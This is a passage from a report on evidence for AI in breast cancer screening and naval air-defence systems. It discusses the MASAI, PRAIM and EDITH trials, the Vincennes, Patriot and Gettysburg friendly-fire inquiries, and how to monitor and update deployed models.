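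The software tagged about 57% of examinations as normal and had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. The radiologist first read these examinations without help, and the software raised an alert only if the radiologist judged them unsuspicious. This order was meant to limit automation bias. In the AI group, radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their assessment after 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Nobody yet knows how many of the women whose alerts they rejected also had cancer.

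Because radiologists could choose which viewer to use, easy cases tended to end up in the AI group. Radiologists could see the "normal" tags in their worklist before choosing, and some read the tagged cases in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest. They had practical reasons for switching. The AI viewer initially could not enlarge all four images together, and annotations did not transfer well between viewers when colleagues met to discuss a case. The imbalance forced Eisemann and colleagues to abandon their original analysis and adjust for which radiologists read each case and whether the software had tagged it as normal.

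| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, before adjustment | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after adjustment | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, before adjustment | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, after adjustment | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjustment more than doubled the apparent gain in detection, to 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), and turned an increase in recalls into a slight decrease. The adjusted result may well be right, since several other methods gave similar results and a check with an imaginary intervention found almost no effect, as it should have. But it depends on a statistical model in a way that MASAI's result does not, because the Swedish researchers assigned women to the groups at random.

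PRAIM also counted only cancers found through screening. Eisemann and colleagues calculate that if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal, there would have been 57% fewer readings, and detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI. Radiologists found only 20 cancers among the 154,891 tagged examinations in the AI group. However, cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed will not appear in the data until follow-up is complete, so this calculation can't yet show that leaving those images unread would be safe.

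There are other reasons for caution. Colbert, Druga and colleagues, in *Trustworthy AI in Health*, a policy paper from Global Health Hub Germany, point out that Vara co-funded the study, that Vara employees were among its authors, and that it was registered eight months after it began. They also say that women were not told AI was involved in their examination, but Eisemann and colleagues say that every site informed women about the software.

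In October 2025 Vara's product received European certification as an independent second reader, and Colbert and colleagues say that the certification was based largely on PRAIM. If so, the evidence doesn't quite match the use, because women in PRAIM had two human readers and the software did not replace either of them.

### EDITH and the decisions of 2026

The United Kingdom is running its own trial, EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health), before deciding whether to change its national programme. BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* described a plan to test five products at 30 sites from April 2025. But recruitment did not begin until November 2026, when CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reported that the trial would cost £10 million and involve nearly 700,000 women. There are no results yet.

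The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast screening programme* (2025), gives a target of 660,000 women. The researchers will randomly assign whole clinic days to one of three arrangements:

- two human readers, as now
- one human reader, followed by AI in place of the second reader
- AI first, then one human reader if the score is low or two if it is high, with the readers able to see the AI's decision

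Humans arbitrate disagreements in the AI arrangements. In the third arrangement, they also arbitrate every case with a very high score. The researchers will look for at least one additional cancer detected per 1,000 women, a target based on MASAI, and no more than two additional recalls per 1,000.

EDITH covers several things that the earlier studies left out. Each centre will use one randomly allocated product, and a later study will compare the products on the same mammograms. The researchers plan to report results by ethnicity, social and economic status and breast density. They will also keep women in their assigned group if the software can't read their images, for example because of implants, since this reflects practice better than leaving them out. Recruitment is expected to continue until November 2028, and the main analysis will come before the interval cancers are known.

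Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have already started to introduce AI-supported screening. It quotes Lång as saying that getting started is "a rather low bar", in principle a matter of connecting the software to existing computer systems. Introducing AI support seems reasonable for a Swedish region that uses the tested version in the way it was tested. Programmes elsewhere also have the harder tasks of checking the threshold on their own images and deciding who will watch for missed cancers.

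Vara's software has also been part of a programme for women at higher risk in Schleswig-Holstein, Germany, since July 2025. Colbert and colleagues say there is little public information about how that programme audits the software or monitors its performance. The programme serves different women from those in PRAIM, so the software's accuracy there needs separate evidence.

The saving in radiologists' time, which is the main attraction for many programmes, can be overstated. The Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* welcomed EDITH but warned that it would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists. Even in MASAI, a radiologist read every examination. The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* quotes Jessie Gommers saying that the trial does not support replacing health professionals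 with AI.

### Deaths, overdiagnosis and other women

Neither MASAI nor PRAIM has shown that AI prevents deaths from breast cancer. Interval cancers are a sensible early measure because they tend to be aggressive, but some respond well to treatment, and some cancers found at screening are fatal. Measuring the effect on deaths would require far more women and many more years, by which time manufacturers would have replaced the software several times. Vara updated its AI models three times during PRAIM.

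Overdiagnosis means finding a cancer that would never have harmed the woman. She may then have unnecessary surgery or radiotherapy. The greatest concern is ductal carcinoma in situ, in which abnormal cells remain inside the milk ducts and may never spread. In PRAIM, AI raised detection of this condition from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. Detection of invasive cancer rose only from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, an increase that could have been due to chance. Lehman and colleagues had found a similar pattern with computer-aided detection in the United States, where more cases of the condition were found with the software, but no more invasive cancers.

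MASAI's results are more encouraging. The European expert panel notes that most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, and thinks this suggests a real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. This is plausible but not conclusive, because a small invasive cancer can grow too slowly to cause harm, especially in an older woman.

The next round of screening should help show whether AI led to overdiagnosis. Including interval cancers, doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in MASAI's AI group and 355 in the other group. If AI mostly found cancers earlier, the AI group should have fewer left to find at the next screening, and the totals should move closer together. If the gap persists, some of the extra cancers were probably overdiagnosed. The comparison will only work if the researchers can account for both groups having AI-supported screening next time.

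Neither study provides evidence on ethnicity. MASAI did not record ethnicity, and Colbert and colleagues could find no public results for Vara's software by ethnicity or social and economic status. Good performance across breast densities is helpful but can't fill this gap, since women may also differ in age at diagnosis, type of cancer and access to earlier screening.

The results may not apply in other countries either. Sweden screens women every 18 months to two years and Britain every three years, so a cancer missed in Britain has longer to grow before the next screening. American programmes usually have one reader, so a trial that compares AI with double reading doesn't show what AI would add there. The MASAI result also applies to only one product, and other products may use different thresholds or miss different cancers.

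### Whether early planning made the difference

Planning might explain why MASAI succeeded where computer-aided detection failed. The Swedish researchers decided in advance how to use the score to divide the work, had a person read every woman's mammogram, scheduled a safety analysis and chose an outcome that could reveal missed cancers. American clinics added computer-aided detection marks to an existing routine, and later studies found that the marks had not helped.

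However, the software had also improved greatly in the meantime, and the two countries organise screening differently. MASAI is also only a partial example of trustworthiness by design. The researchers planned from the start how to use and test Transpara, but it was a finished commercial product, and they did not build its model around the Swedish programme. The trial is therefore good evidence that a hospital can introduce existing software safely if it redesigns the work around it, but it provides little evidence about whether safeguards have to be built into the model.

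PRAIM had planned features too, including the delayed alerts, training for radiologists and live monitoring by the manufacturer. The same planning omitted a zoom function and left the viewers poorly connected, and both gaps affected which cases radiologists read with AI. The study did not compare delayed alerts with immediate ones, so it can't show how many of the 204 cancers radiologists would have found with a simpler display.

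No study has randomly assigned women to the same software with and without one of these features. The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD came closer by comparing different ways of dividing the work on the same women's images. Eisemann and colleagues report that AI plus one radiologist found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with 4% fewer recalls. The radiologists could not see the AI's results, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, so the study provides no evidence about marks or displayed scores.

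EDITH will provide another partial test, because each centre will use the same product in two arrangements. But the arrangements differ in several ways, including the number of human readers and whether they see the AI's decision. The researchers also plan to compare each arrangement with standard reading rather than with the other. To isolate the effect of showing the score, they would need to vary only whether readers see it.

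## Evidence from combat management systems

No navy has published a study comparable to the Swedish screening trial. The public evidence on software that helps crews judge air threats comes mainly from accident inquiries, with some from press accounts of trials at sea and a British report on a simulator study. The accidents mostly involved conventional automation, in which programmers write the rules, rather than machine learning. They are still informative because a learned model on a warship would depend on the same radars, identification signals, screens and crews.

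### From radar echo to weapon

Suppose an aircraft takes off from a coastal airport 45 nautical miles from a warship and flies towards it at 6 nautical miles a minute. If the commanding officer wants to decide before the aircraft comes within 10 nautical miles, the crew has just under six minutes.

The radar first has to detect the aircraft among echoes from land, waves and weather. If it fails, the crew has nothing on the screen to question and can learn of the miss only from another ship or aircraft.

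The combat management system then forms a numbered track. The system may confuse two aircraft whose paths cross, or two ships may give the same aircraft different numbers. An operator watching the track can notice if its speed or height suddenly jumps, but an officer who only hears the number over the intercom can't.

Identification relies heavily on the transponder check, known as identification friend or foe (IFF). The reply may be missing, out of date or from another aircraft. The operator at the identification console may see such problems, but the commanding officer may see only the resulting label. Flight schedules are of limited help because airliners run late.

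Threat evaluation combines the label with the aircraft's distance, speed, course and height. An airliner and an attacker can both fly straight at a ship, so it matters whether the aircraft is climbing or descending. Anyone with the track's figures on their console can check this if they have a few seconds.

Finally, the system works out which weapon can reach the aircraft and when, and may do so correctly even if the aircraft is the wrong target. The commanding officer or the crew of a nearby ship can still object, but both may be relying on a label an operator attached several minutes earlier.

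### The *Vincennes* and Iran Air Flight 655

The cruiser *Vincennes* carried Aegis, an American combat system that links a powerful radar to the ship's computers, displays and missiles. After the *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony.

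The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off, 27 minutes late, from an airfield that Iranian fighters also used. The crew first detected the airliner seven minutes and five seconds before deciding to fire. By then, the captain had known about it for about four minutes and had spent most of that time on the gunboats.

One operator reported an IFF code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, but the tapes contain only a different code, in a mode that airliners use. The operator's equipment picked up replies from a selected area, which he had to move by hand to follow an aircraft. He had first placed it over the airfield, so the code he reported may have come from a military aircraft there. Another operator then labelled the track "F-14" on the main display. One officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge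 him.

The airliner climbed steadily to about 13,000 feet, but several of the crew thought it was descending, and the ship later reported the airliner's height as 7,800 feet. The main display could not show height in real time. The captain's air defence adviser had the correct figure available on his console, but passed on reports from a colleague who was by then shouting. Medical specialists who advised the inquiry suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people who expect an attack misread information that doesn't fit.

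There is evidence on the tapes of another possible cause. The airliner's track was first numbered 4474, which the system then replaced with 4131. When an operator called up 4474 a few minutes later, it belonged to a contact 110 miles away that was flying at 448 knots. The ship later reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots, when it was actually about 385. The similarity may be a coincidence, but anyone who called up the old number would have read another aircraft's figures.

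Senior officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that this one report decided whether the captain of the *Vincennes* fired. He thought the captain would have had to treat even an unidentified aircraft as hostile, because it had left a military airfield, was closing on the ship and did not answer warnings. The captain of a nearby frigate, the *Sides*, judged the aircraft harmless, partly because its course would not bring it close to his ship, whereas it was heading towards the *Vincennes*.

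The inquiry was limited because the American military was investigating itself and did not have the airliner's flight recorder or wreckage. The tapes are strong evidence about the aircraft's height, since the crew of the *Sides* also saw it climbing. But the investigators could not extract data from the display system, so they could not establish what the captain and two other senior officers had called up on their consoles.

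### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is a land-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries fired on a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The software had classified one aircraft as a missile attacking the battery's radar and the other as a ballistic missile.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, identified three shortcomings. The military IFF equipment performed very poorly. Patriot batteries, warships and radar aircraft did not share a reliable picture of the sky. Finally, Patriot's software, displays and procedures suited a heavy missile attack. The system ran largely automatically and its operators had learned to trust the software, but the actual war involved nine engagements of ballistic missiles and about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft.

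The U.S. Army Research Laboratory puts the share of engagements that hit friendly forces at 18%, which matches two out of eleven. Measured against all 41,000 flights, the same two wrongful shootings come to about 1 in 20,000, which looks excellent. Similarly, most screening alarms are false because even a low error rate among the many healthy people screened can produce more false alarms than there are real cases.

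Training made matters worse. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), control officers had spent 12 years concentrating on ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied".

The automatic approach served a purpose, since Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage. The Defense Science Board still recommended more operator control and safe corridors for returning aircraft. It noted that many training exercises had already revealed the poor IFF performance, and was puzzled that nobody had the resolve to fix it. Because the armed forces already knew about the fault, more testing would not have helped much.

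### The *Gettysburg* and the returning fighters

On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the American cruiser *Gettysburg* fired on two F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship missiles fired by the Houthi movement in Yemen. One of the cruiser's missiles destroyed a jet after its two crew members had ejected, and another passed just behind the second jet. According to the American Homefront Project (2025), the cruiser had the latest version of the Aegis combat system.

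Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) draws on the Navy's investigation. People on the *Gettysburg* believed all friendly aircraft had landed, and somebody labelled the two jets "unknown". The crew also assumed the IFF equipment and Link 16, a data network that shares aircraft positions, were working. Link 16 had been down for about three hours that evening. After the first report of the engagement, the officer in charge of the strike group's watch gave no order to stop firing for almost five minutes.

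The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the IFF system had several intermittent faults, including out-of-date replies and replies it failed to match with other sensor data. The crew on watch didn't know it had failed. They had reduced the ship's radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the engagement. Navy officers told reporters that the IFF software problem affected ships across the fleet, and that the Navy had since spent over $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis.

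Investigators still mostly blamed the captain, whose decision they called "neither reasonable nor prudent". Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes their finding that watch crews across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the accident. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) adds that the crew relied too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology.

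The Navy's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), attributes the accident to too little joint training, poor cohesion and a failure to challenge mistakes. It doesn't mention the IFF or software faults. The Navy also redacted many of the investigation's conclusions, so outsiders can't judge how much each fault contributed.

### Which faults could have been designed out

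The inquiries support a rough division into four kinds of fault.

| | *Vincennes*, 1988 | Patriot, 2003 | *Gettysburg*, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and equipment | Aegis worked as designed, but an operator had to move the IFF search area by hand | Very poor IFF; two aircraft classified as missiles | IFF and Link 16 faults; a software problem across the fleet |
| Display | No height on the main display; air corridor drawn as a single line | Poorly suited to skies full of friendly aircraft | Crew unaware that IFF had failed |
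| Training | An inexperienced officer in a key air defence post | Operators taught to trust the software | Ship with its strike group for only 7 of the previous 45 days |
| Decision to fire | Investigators called it prudent | Largely automatic procedure | Investigators called it neither reasonable nor prudent |

The display faults on the *Vincennes* look the easiest to prevent. An arrow beside the track could have shown that the airliner was climbing. The air corridor was 20 miles wide, but the screen showed it as a line slightly west of the true centre. The captain counted the aircraft's distance from the centreline against it, although it was only three or four miles off and well inside the corridor. Crowe recommended studying an indicator for climbing or descending, and the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that the Defense Secretary promised changes to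 the displays. Correcting these faults didn't require a new radar or machine learning, so designers could have done it before the ship sailed. Even with better displays, the captain might still have fired if Crowe was right about his reasoning.

On the *Gettysburg*, a prominent warning that the IFF data were out of date would have directly addressed the crew's false belief. The software fault was a design failure that engineers could correct later, once the Navy was willing to pay for it. The $55 million for the corrections is slightly less than the $60 million at which the Navy valued another F/A-18 that the *Truman* lost in May 2025. That comparison doesn't show what the same corrections would have cost during development.

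Better software would have helped less with the training and command failures. One official told investigators that two days of sailing together hadn't given the strike group's crews enough time to find out what didn't work and try something else.

An older Patriot failure is a clearer example of a software fault. In 1991 a battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that killed 28 Americans. The Register (2004) quotes government auditors who traced the failure to the weapons control computer's software. A small error in how the software calculated time grew the longer the battery ran, and the Dhahran battery had been running for more than 100 hours. A long enough test could have exposed the fault before the war.

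### What carries over to machine learning

Weapons can be automatic without using AI. In *Introduction to Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, Schraagen gives the examples of Phalanx and Goalkeeper, conventionally programmed guns that can defend a ship at short range without human intervention. Schraagen also expects armed forces to add AI to their existing systems rather than buy it as a separate product. If so, much naval AI will be added to ships whose sensors and displays are already fixed, however early its developers start thinking about trustworthiness.

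A learned model would inherit faults in its inputs. If developers trained it on recordings in which friendly aircraft nearly always answered the IFF signal, it might treat a missing reply as strong evidence of an enemy. On the *Gettysburg*, such a model could have repeated the crew's mistake and given it the apparent authority of a score. Developers can reduce this risk by including cases of broken IFF equipment and lost data links in the training data. Operators would still be prone to automation bias, whether a programmer's rule or a trained network produced the score.

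Engineers traced the Dhahran failure to a particular calculation, which they could rarely do with a trained network. But a model that weighs many clues together might recognise a climbing airliner more reliably than a few fixed rules. The accidents can't show whether it would, because none of these crews had such a model.

### STARTLE and SYCOIEA at sea

The Royal Navy first tried AI for this work at sea in May 2021, during Formidable Shield, a NATO exercise off Scotland and Norway. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence used at sea for first time* describes two programs on the destroyer HMS *Dragon* and the frigate HMS *Lancaster*. STARTLE, from the company Roke, monitors the air picture and alerts operators to possible dangers. SYCOIEA, from CGI, ranks threats and recommends a weapon or other countermeasure. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) led the work,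 and the crews used the programs against live supersonic missiles.

The Royal Navy's *Navy tests artificial intelligence against supersonic missiles* (2021) claims that SYCOIEA helps teams to identify missiles and choose weapons faster than even the most experienced operator could. The article's only evidence that users benefit is the impressions of those on board, including a leading seaman who identified missiles "more quickly than usual" and felt he had outwitted the operations room.

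Neither account gives the number of missiles, the time saved or the rate of false alarms, and neither describes a comparison with a crew working without the programs. The trial did show that the software could run beside a real ship's radar and combat system, which is a necessary step that laboratory tests can't replace. But the software's speed against an expected missile is little evidence that it would recognise an airliner, and a better trial would have reported both its speed and its ability to recognise airliners.

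### The Intelligent Ship evaluations

Dstl has published much more about Intelligent Ship, a project to study how several AI programs and a small crew might run a warship together. *Intelligent Ship Phase 2* (Cooke and Tate, 2023) describes four evaluations in a simulated operations room. The programs covered navigation, planning, engineering and damage control, and SYCOIEA handled threat evaluation. In the scenario, a British ship gathered information ahead of a carrier group that was to break a blockade of the English Channel.

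The operators were a small group of Dstl's military advisers, who played roles such as commanding officer, air warfare officer and marine engineer. In the final evaluation they completed five runs. In some runs each program advised its operator separately, while in others the programs also exchanged information and tasks. The researchers used questionnaires to measure workload, situational awareness and trust in automation, and studied recordings of the operators and their screens.

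Connecting the programs seemed to make operators feel less rushed, and perhaps reduced their mental effort. But it also seemed to make them less aware of what was happening in the planning and transit parts of the scenario. Operators also reported being less inclined to trust the connected programs.

Cooke and Tate call the results only "indicative". The operators had little training on the programs and never swapped roles, so the effect of a program was hard to separate from the effect of the person using it. The connected runs also came first, at least in the planning and transit scenarios. The operators knew the scenario better by the later runs, which could explain why their awareness was higher when the programs worked separately. Practice is less likely to explain the difference in workload, because it should have made the later runs feel easier rather than more hurried.

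The evaluations did not establish whether the AI led to better decisions. They concentrated on usability, and a questionnaire about trust can't measure how often a crew would fire on the wrong aircraft. Cooke and Tate also thought it impractical to compare the system with current practice at this stage, because a new system with a small, barely trained team would be competing with mature equipment and large, experienced crews.

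The project offers some direct evidence about early planning. The team chose programs to cover a broad range of naval tasks, and some developers had designed theirs for full automation and added screens for operators later. The resulting mixture of styles could confuse or frustrate people using several programs at once. In the first two evaluations, operators kept asking each other whether the system was carrying out their instructions, because many automatic processes gave no confirmation. The developers built a dashboard to show this, but the servers could not run it alongside the other programs during the final evaluation. Cooke and Tate conclude that designers should consider operators' needs early and throughout development. This lesson is reasonable, but nobody built a second version around those needs to measure the improvement.

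Another program, Blue Mirror, predicted the ship's course from what an enemy could see, and was more accurate than simple benchmarks. Operators need to predict what their own system will do, but an enemy may benefit from predicting it too. Safe navigation follows known rules, so some predictability is unsurprising.

### Current programmes and what officers want

Missile defence agencies are still asking for basic improvements. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit was inviting companies to propose software that combines radar, satellite images, video and intelligence reports into a constantly updated account of threats. According to the invitation, existing tools "struggle to distinguish closely spaced objects" and to keep their descriptions of threats up to date. The invitation is a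 useful official statement of current tools' weaknesses, but it provides no evidence that any software of the kind requested works.

Public accounts of what serving officers want are scarce and often general. CIMSEC's *Accelerate Human-Machine Teaming in the Maritime Operations Center*, a note addressed to the head of the US Navy, argues that watch crews will need transparency, reliability and thorough training before they trust AI to help with threat detection and targeting. Navy Leaders' *Trustworthy AI* (2023), a conference agenda, lists an operator's talk on calibrated trust. The talk used a near miss aboard a deployed British destroyer as its example, but the agenda gives no details of the incident.

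*What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027*, by the retired American officer Babick, gives the most specific list of requirements. (An XO is a ship's second-in-command.) Babick wants AI that runs without an outside connection, shows the data and reasoning behind its advice, states its uncertainty and fails "loudly enough" for the crew to notice. Before accepting a tool, the XO should ask whether the crew can do the job by hand and still practises it.

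Babick works for a company that develops AI for use at sea, so the emphasis on running it aboard the ship may suit his employer. But the *Gettysburg* accident is good evidence for the demand that failures be obvious. Most of Babick's examples concern maintenance, reports and training, where a crew can usually check the advice before anyone gets hurt. These uses may be better places to start than threat evaluation.

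### Testing without a randomised trial

A navy can't test a combat management system on the scale of a randomised breast screening trial, which can count cancers among 100,000 women. It can't arrange that many attacks, and it would be unethical to leave half its ships with worse protection during a real attack to measure the difference. Enemies also change their methods once they learn about a new defence. Secrecy is a further obstacle, since attackers could use a published table of missed threats to get through.

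Navies could still run randomised experiments in simulators. Suppose crews wrongly treat an airliner as hostile in 10% of difficult simulated cases, and a navy wants to know whether AI halves that figure. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, it would need about 430 cases with the AI and 430 without it, or more if the same crew tends to repeat its mistakes. One simulator running ten half-hour cases a day would take about 86 days. This experiment would be much larger than Intelligent Ship, which managed five runs, but still possible. The navy could publish the error rates for airliners while keeping the details of the threats secret.

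Simulation is already part of normal military testing. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, reported in 2005 that evaluating a Patriot battalion required real equipment connected to simulators, with realistic numbers of targets that included friendly aircraft. Patriot units had shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, which made the need to include them obvious. Such testing can take months. According to a later DOT&E report, soldiers began testing a new Patriot software version in May 2012, and the test ended in January 2013 with the second of its regression tests, which check that changes have not broken something that used to work.

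Replaying recorded data is cheaper and more realistic in some respects. Designers could show the *Vincennes* tapes to crews who don't recognise the case, give half of them a display with a climb indicator, and count how many in each group call the aircraft hostile. But a recorded aircraft can't respond to the crew, so even if they radio a clearer warning, the airliner will still fly the course it flew in 1988.

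Live exercises test the radar, data links and tired crews together in real weather. They may also reveal faults in how ships' systems work together that no supplier would find alone, if the ships spend enough time together. But organisers keep civil aircraft away from live missiles, so exercises are a better test of how fast a crew reacts than of whether it holds fire when it should.

A red team plays the enemy and tries to defeat the system. It might jam the data link just before friendly jets return. Red teams are good at finding weaknesses, but their results can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because they choose the hardest cases they can think of. Someone with the money and authority to act on their findings also needs to be responsible for doing so, and evidently no such person was responsible for Patriot's IFF problem before 2003.

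## Monitoring, updating and withdrawing a system in use

Test results describe one version of a system, used with particular equipment and people at a particular time. Drift is a change in data or surroundings after deployment that makes a model less accurate, and it can happen even if nobody changes the model. For example, a hospital may buy a new scanner or start inviting younger women for screening, or an opponent may learn to fly lower. Radiologists may also come to rely on scores they used to check.

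### What changes after release

Differences in the software and settings of screening equipment can greatly affect an AI system's results. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) collected data on 498 British X-ray systems of seven models. Each model was in use with two to seven versions of its software, and some clinics had their own image settings. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* (de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues, 2023) found that the share of women an AI system would recall roughly tripled after an upgrade to the X-ray equipment's software. Mackenzie and colleagues cite a fourfold rise after an upgrade whose effect on the images was hardly visible.

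The NHS trial of Google's software is an example of drift. The developers had set the alarm threshold using images from 2016, and the trial began in November 2023. According to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the software would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. After about two weeks, the researchers adjusted the threshold, and the software's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. They had aimed to stay within two percentage points of the first readers, who by then were recalling 4.7% at both services. At the second service, the software's rate was still 5.3 points higher than the first readers' rate. No patient was affected, because the software's results played no part in their care.

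The software still ranked women with cancer above those without it as reliably as before. The fault was therefore mostly in the threshold, which is easy to change, but resetting the threshold isn't always enough. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial product on 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three types of machine. With one threshold for all three types, the software missed 12 of the 33 cancers that screening had found on the Philips machines. A separate threshold for each type reduced this to eight. That figure may be optimistic, because the researchers chose the thresholds and measured the results on the same images. They suggest that some clinics may have to stop using AI on certain machines.

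### Detecting drift in a screening programme

The quickest checks are on the software's inputs. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a hospital system that first runs each new model without showing clinicians its results. It then logs every input, output and model version, and whether the clinician agreed. Such a log can show a new scanner setting on the day it appears, but not whether the setting affects accuracy.

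A manufacturer can also monitor the scores its software gives. Aguilar, Pacilè and colleagues (2023) compared the spread of scores at four American centres with a reference in *Monitoring Methodology for an AI Tool for Breast Cancer Screening*. The correlations were between 0.975 and 0.998, and the researchers, who worked for the manufacturer, concluded that the software was behaving as expected. This method would catch a serious malfunction, but cancer is so rare that software could start missing many cases with almost no effect on the overall spread.

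Comparing the software with radiologists gives results within weeks, but radiologists' decisions also change over time. In the NHS trial, they had become more cautious about recalling healthy women since 2016. Radiologists who see the software's scores may also follow them, so agreement could remain high while the software gets worse. A programme can reduce this problem by having radiologists read a random sample of cases without the scores.

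Only outcomes show directly how many cancers the software misses. Suppose a programme screens 37,500 women a year, 300 of whom have cancer, and the software's sensitivity falls from 80% to 74%. It would flag 222 cancers a year instead of 240. The programme decides to investigate if the software flags 228 or fewer.

- If sensitivity is still 80%, this rule raises a false alarm about 5% of the time.
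- If sensitivity has fallen to 74%, the rule detects the fall about 80% of the time.

With six months' cases and a similar false alarm rate, the chance of detecting the fall is only slightly better than even, and with one month's cases it is about one in five. The share of women flagged wouldn't reveal the problem either, because 18 fewer alarms among 37,500 women would lower it by only 0.05 percentage points.

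The programme also has to wait for its 300 cancers to be diagnosed. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, counted interval cancers in Norway for 24 months after screening. On that basis, the figures for women screened in 2027 would be complete at the end of 2029. In Britain, which screens every three years, they would be complete at the end of 2030.

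| Signal | When it is available | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner model and software version | The same day | Whether a change affects accuracy |
| Share of women flagged | About two weeks | A fall in sensitivity |
| Cancers that radiologists found and the software did not flag | A few months | Cancers that both missed |
| Interval cancers | Up to two or three years | Problems in small groups of women |

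The NHS researchers estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points requires 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each group of women. If a tenth of this programme's cancers are in very dense breasts, the programme would need at least five years to collect that many, and by then it would probably be using different software. Regional or national monitoring is the only realistic way to detect such a problem sooner.

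### Monitoring a combat system

If an aircraft turns away after a radio warning, a warship's crew may never learn whether it meant to attack. Months may also pass without a relevant case. Harmless aircraft are easier to check, because the navy can later compare the ship's tracks with airline records. Counting the airliners that the software wrongly ranked as the top threat would measure false alarms, but not missed attacks.

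Opponents change their tactics to defeat the software, whereas medical scanners change for other reasons. A new tactic can suddenly make a model unreliable, and its good record against the old tactic would then be misleading. Navies can test for this by running simulated attacks through the ship's system during quiet watches and revising them as intelligence comes in, although this only tests attacks that somebody has thought of.

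Checking the inputs is probably more valuable at sea than in a clinic. The watch crew on the *Gettysburg* didn't know that their equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had failed. If a ship expects six friendly jets and none answers the identification signal, the most likely cause is faulty equipment, and a simple program could display a warning about it. Sofia and colleagues stress that military systems must cope with disrupted or missing connections. These checks have to run on board because a ship may be unable to send its logs ashore when they matter most.

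### Planned updates

The FDA evaluates a medical device at one point in time and assumes that it will stay largely the same. Changes generally require a further submission, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. This process is poorly suited to a model that needs regular retraining, so in 2019 the agency proposed the predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes future changes when it first applies for authorisation.

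The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) says the plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their likely effects. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, but the lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025) point out that it must make them exactly as described. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* adds that a plan does not allow a model to keep learning by itself, and does not cover new intended uses or unrestricted replacement of the model.

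A plan for breast-screening software might allow retraining on images from a new scanner, provided that sensitivity stays above a stated limit in each category of breast density. If the software was authorised to assist radiologists, the plan could not allow it to start clearing women without a radiologist, because that would be a new intended use.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs. The updated version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. The developers excluded from the test set any patient whose data they had used for training. Before releasing the update, they also had to show that it was no worse than the old version for particular groups of patients.

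Comparing individual cases is useful too, because an update that is better on average can still be worse for some patients. Larsen and colleagues found that the newer version of Transpara, the software used in the Swedish trial, gave its top score to more of the 737 cancers found at screening, but 11 of them lost the top score. Of 200 interval cancers, 23 gained it and 24 lost it. A hospital could run both versions on the same cases for a few weeks and have radiologists look at those where the results differ. *Early and accelerated access programs for medical devices in the European Union* recommends introducing updates in stages where appropriate, with rules agreed in advance for going back to the old version.

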